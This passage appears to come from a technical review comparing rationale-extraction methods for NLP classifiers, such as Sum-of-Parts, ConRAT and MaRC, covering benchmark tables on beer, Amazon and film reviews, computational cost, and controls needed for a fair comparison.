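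The argument could still be right if the text model spreads its weight over more groups than the image model does. Counting the groups with non-zero weight in both models would show whether it does. Another possible cause is that the highest probability cannot fall below 0.5 in a two-class task, whereas it can fall almost to zero with the photographs' thousand classes.

The photograph scores are hard to interpret, though. XDNN, an image network in the same comparison, misclassifies 87 per cent of the photographs. If the deletion test counts every wrong prediction as 1, XDNN should score at least about 0.87, but You and colleagues report 0.210. Either they did not apply the rule to photographs, or "wrong" means something other than disagreeing with the label. The scores for the two tasks may therefore follow different rules.

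A more direct test of whether the groups compensate for one another would run the frozen BERT on the text twice, first without the tokens of one group and then without the tokens of all groups with non-zero weight. If the groups do compensate, the first removal should change the prediction little and the second should change it a lot.

### ConRAT and single spans

In the beer experiment, every baseline selects one unbroken span per review. Antognini and Faltings trained each baseline five times, once for each aspect's rating. They trained ConRAT once, on the overall rating alone, and pruned its ten concepts to five. The table gives accuracy and the average F1 against the human sentence labels, both as percentages, for two span lengths.

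| Method | 10 tokens: accuracy | 10 tokens: F1 | 20 tokens: accuracy | 20 tokens: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 84.4 | 23.2 | 81.1 | 24.9 |
| The same, with complement predictor | 83.1 | 18.6 | 80.5 | 25.0 |
| Invariant rationalization | 81.9 | 25.5 | 82.9 | 34.8 |
| ConRAT | 91.3 | 28.0 | 91.4 | 44.9 |

ConRAT agrees best with the labels on average, although it had less information about the aspects than the other methods. With 20-token spans, it leads on all five aspects. With 10-token spans, it leads only on taste and on overall impression, the one rating it was trained on; invariant rationalization leads on appearance, and Lei and colleagues' method leads on aroma and palate.

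The accuracy column is less fair to the baselines. ConRAT's accuracy is for the overall rating. Each baseline learned to predict five ratings but has a single accuracy figure, so it is unclear whether that figure and ConRAT's are for the same task. ConRAT also predicts from up to five spans, which can total 100 of the 184 words in an average review, while a baseline predicts from 20 words.

Unlike most of the baselines, ConRAT was also trained with a teacher model that reads the full text. Without the teacher, the five-concept version is only two points more accurate than the best baseline with ten-token spans. Its F1 hardly changes, so its lead in overlap doesn't depend on the teacher.

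The choice of data matters even more. Antognini and Faltings kept the natural correlation between ratings, which they consider more realistic and harder. Words about other aspects then help to predict the aroma rating, and with ten-token spans, only 33.3 per cent of the words chosen by the method of Lei and colleagues were about aroma. On reviews selected for weak correlation, the original version of that method reached 95.1 per cent while selecting a similar share of the text. ConRAT's penalties on similar concepts may protect it from this problem, but the comparison can't show how it would rank on the less correlated reviews.

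The Amazon experiment separates the effect of using several groups from the effects of the rest of ConRAT's design. It uses 30-token spans and no teacher. One baseline, CAR, from *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), learns to make one selection of text that supports the label and another that counts against it.

| Method | Accuracy | F1, evidence for the label | F1, evidence against |
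|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 75.5 | 23.8 | – |
| The same, with complement predictor | 70.0 | 36.0 | – |
| Invariant rationalization | 71.5 | 32.4 | – |
| CAR | 73.6 | 24.2 | 32.2 |
| ConRAT, one concept | 75.5 | 41.3 | – |
| ConRAT, two concepts | 75.3 | 24.6 | 6.5 |
| ConRAT, six concepts pruned to two | 75.4 | 36.6 | 23.6 |

The markings are the first 50 tokens after "pros:" or "cons:", so a 30-token span can reach an F1 of at most 75, and a randomly placed span would score about 17. ConRAT finds the evidence for the label best with one concept, which makes it a single-rationale method. Its large lead over Lei and colleagues' method must therefore come from something other than groups, such as the way it chooses or summarizes a span. Adding concepts lowers F1 and leaves accuracy almost unchanged.

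The extra concepts can help only in finding evidence against the label. With two concepts, ConRAT finds less of this evidence than selecting random spans would. Even when it starts with six concepts and prunes them, it finds less than CAR, which is trained to select such evidence.

### Optimising a mask for each text

A third approach needs neither a trained selector nor several groups. Brinner and Zarrieß (2023), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, take a trained classifier and search for the best mask for one text at a time. The method, MaRC, fades words in the same way as their later self-training method, and adjusts the mask by gradient descent to minimise

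−ln p(class | words inside the mask) + ln p(class | words outside it) + penalties

The penalties favour small masks and long phrases. With the invented probabilities from the earlier beer review example, keeping "taste" and "flat" gives −ln 0.85 + ln 0.30 = −1.04, while keeping "not" and "bad" gives −ln 0.20 + ln 0.95 = 1.56. The search therefore strongly favours the criticism.

On film reviews, Brinner and Zarrieß report a token F1 against human markings of 0.473 for MaRC and 0.425 to 0.436 for the gradient methods, LIME, and Shapley value sampling (a method related to SHAP). Without its term for the words outside the mask, MaRC's token F1 fell to 0.396 and its comprehensiveness from 0.518 to 0.304. They did not compare MaRC with trained rationale extractors, partly because those don't explain an existing classifier.

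In their later work on self-training, Brinner and Zarrieß compared MaRC and the jointly trained methods on film reviews and on INAS, the collection of abstracts about invasive species. AUPRC measures agreement with human markings, and higher is better in every column.

| Method | Film reviews: agreement | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | INAS: agreement | INAS: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
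| MaRC | 0.428 | 0.478 | 0.366 | 0.459 |
| Network trained to imitate MaRC | 0.565 | 0.652 | 0.431 | 0.503 |
| Shapley values | 0.442 | 0.827 | 0.309 | 0.587 |
| Lei and colleagues | 0.516 | 0.210 | 0.272 | 0.367 |
| The same, with complement predictor | 0.458 | 0.354 | 0.287 | 0.472 |
| A2R | 0.474 | 0.320 | 0.268 | 0.338 |

The jointly trained methods agree with people better than MaRC does on film reviews, but worse on INAS. An INAS abstract can belong to several classes, and MaRC makes a separate mask for each class, while the joint methods make one selection for all of them. Some of the benefit expected from groups may therefore come simply from having one rationale per class.

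The comprehensiveness scores need more caution because MaRC's objective contains nearly the same quantity. The methods also explain different classifiers, an ordinary BERT for MaRC and its own predictor for each joint method.

The network trained to imitate MaRC matches human rationales better than the masks it learned from. Brinner and Zarrieß suggest that a mask optimised for one text reflects chance features of that text, while a network trained on many texts learns mostly what they have in common. This result is a reason to train a selector even when it is possible to optimise a mask for each text directly. The comparison includes no method that learns groups, so it can't show how Sum-of-Parts or ConRAT would rank.

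### Cost

FRESH runs its final classifier once per text, after another model has scored the tokens. Sum-of-Parts runs its backbone up to 20 times per text, once per group, and its selector adds nearly as much computation as another run. A graphics card can process the groups in parallel, so this may take much less time than 20 runs in sequence.

The amount of computation also depends on how the program removes tokens. For 20 groups from a 300-token passage, BERT processes 1,200 tokens if the program deletes the unselected tokens and 6,000 if it replaces them with blanks. ConRAT's spans are short, so it adds little computation. It also needs one round of training, compared with five for the baselines.

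To keep computation equal, You and colleagues gave LIME, SHAP and RISE 20 passes each. The limit is fair in that sense, but LIME then has to estimate about 300 token scores from 20 observations, so its poor result on MultiRC may reflect the limit more than the method. Archipelago tests pairs of tokens, and a 300-token passage has 44,850 pairs. MaRC usually needs hundreds of passes, each with a gradient, and Brinner and Zarrieß report two to three minutes per text with BERT. Once trained, the network that imitates MaRC needs only one pass.

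### Conditions for a fair comparison

The two main tests differ in more than the number of groups:

| Condition | Sum-of-Parts and FRESH, MultiRC | ConRAT and single spans, beer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | same BERT | similar recurrent networks |
| Training labels | same | overall rating against aspect ratings |
| Share of text available | up to 20 selections against one | up to five spans against one |
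| Predictor trained on selections | neither | both |
| Predictor runs per text | up to 20 against one | several against one |
| Full-text teacher | neither | ConRAT, but not most baselines |

The simplest way to isolate the effect of groups is to train Sum-of-Parts on MultiRC with one group and with several, keeping everything else the same. The single group should cover as much of the text as the several groups combined. A second comparison could use a single group with the usual 20 per cent coverage.

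The effect of retraining needs to be tested separately. The experiment would run both methods once with the same frozen BERT and once with each method training a predictor on the words it selects. A BERT trained on random masks and then frozen could serve as a third predictor for both.

The single-rationale method could also be run 20 times to equalise computation, for example by averaging the predictions of 20 separately trained models. Another useful control is Sum-of-Parts with random groups and a trained weighting module. If random groups did as well, the gain would come from averaging over many fragments, and learning which words belong together would add nothing to accuracy.

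Finally, both methods should be tested on the same questions, and the test set should be large enough to detect a small difference. Suppose exactly one of the two methods is right on 10 per cent of examples. With 101 examples, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about three percentage points, so a two-point gap could easily be due to chance. With all 4,848 test examples, it is about half a point, or somewhat more because several questions share a passage, so a two-point gap would be clear evidence of a difference.
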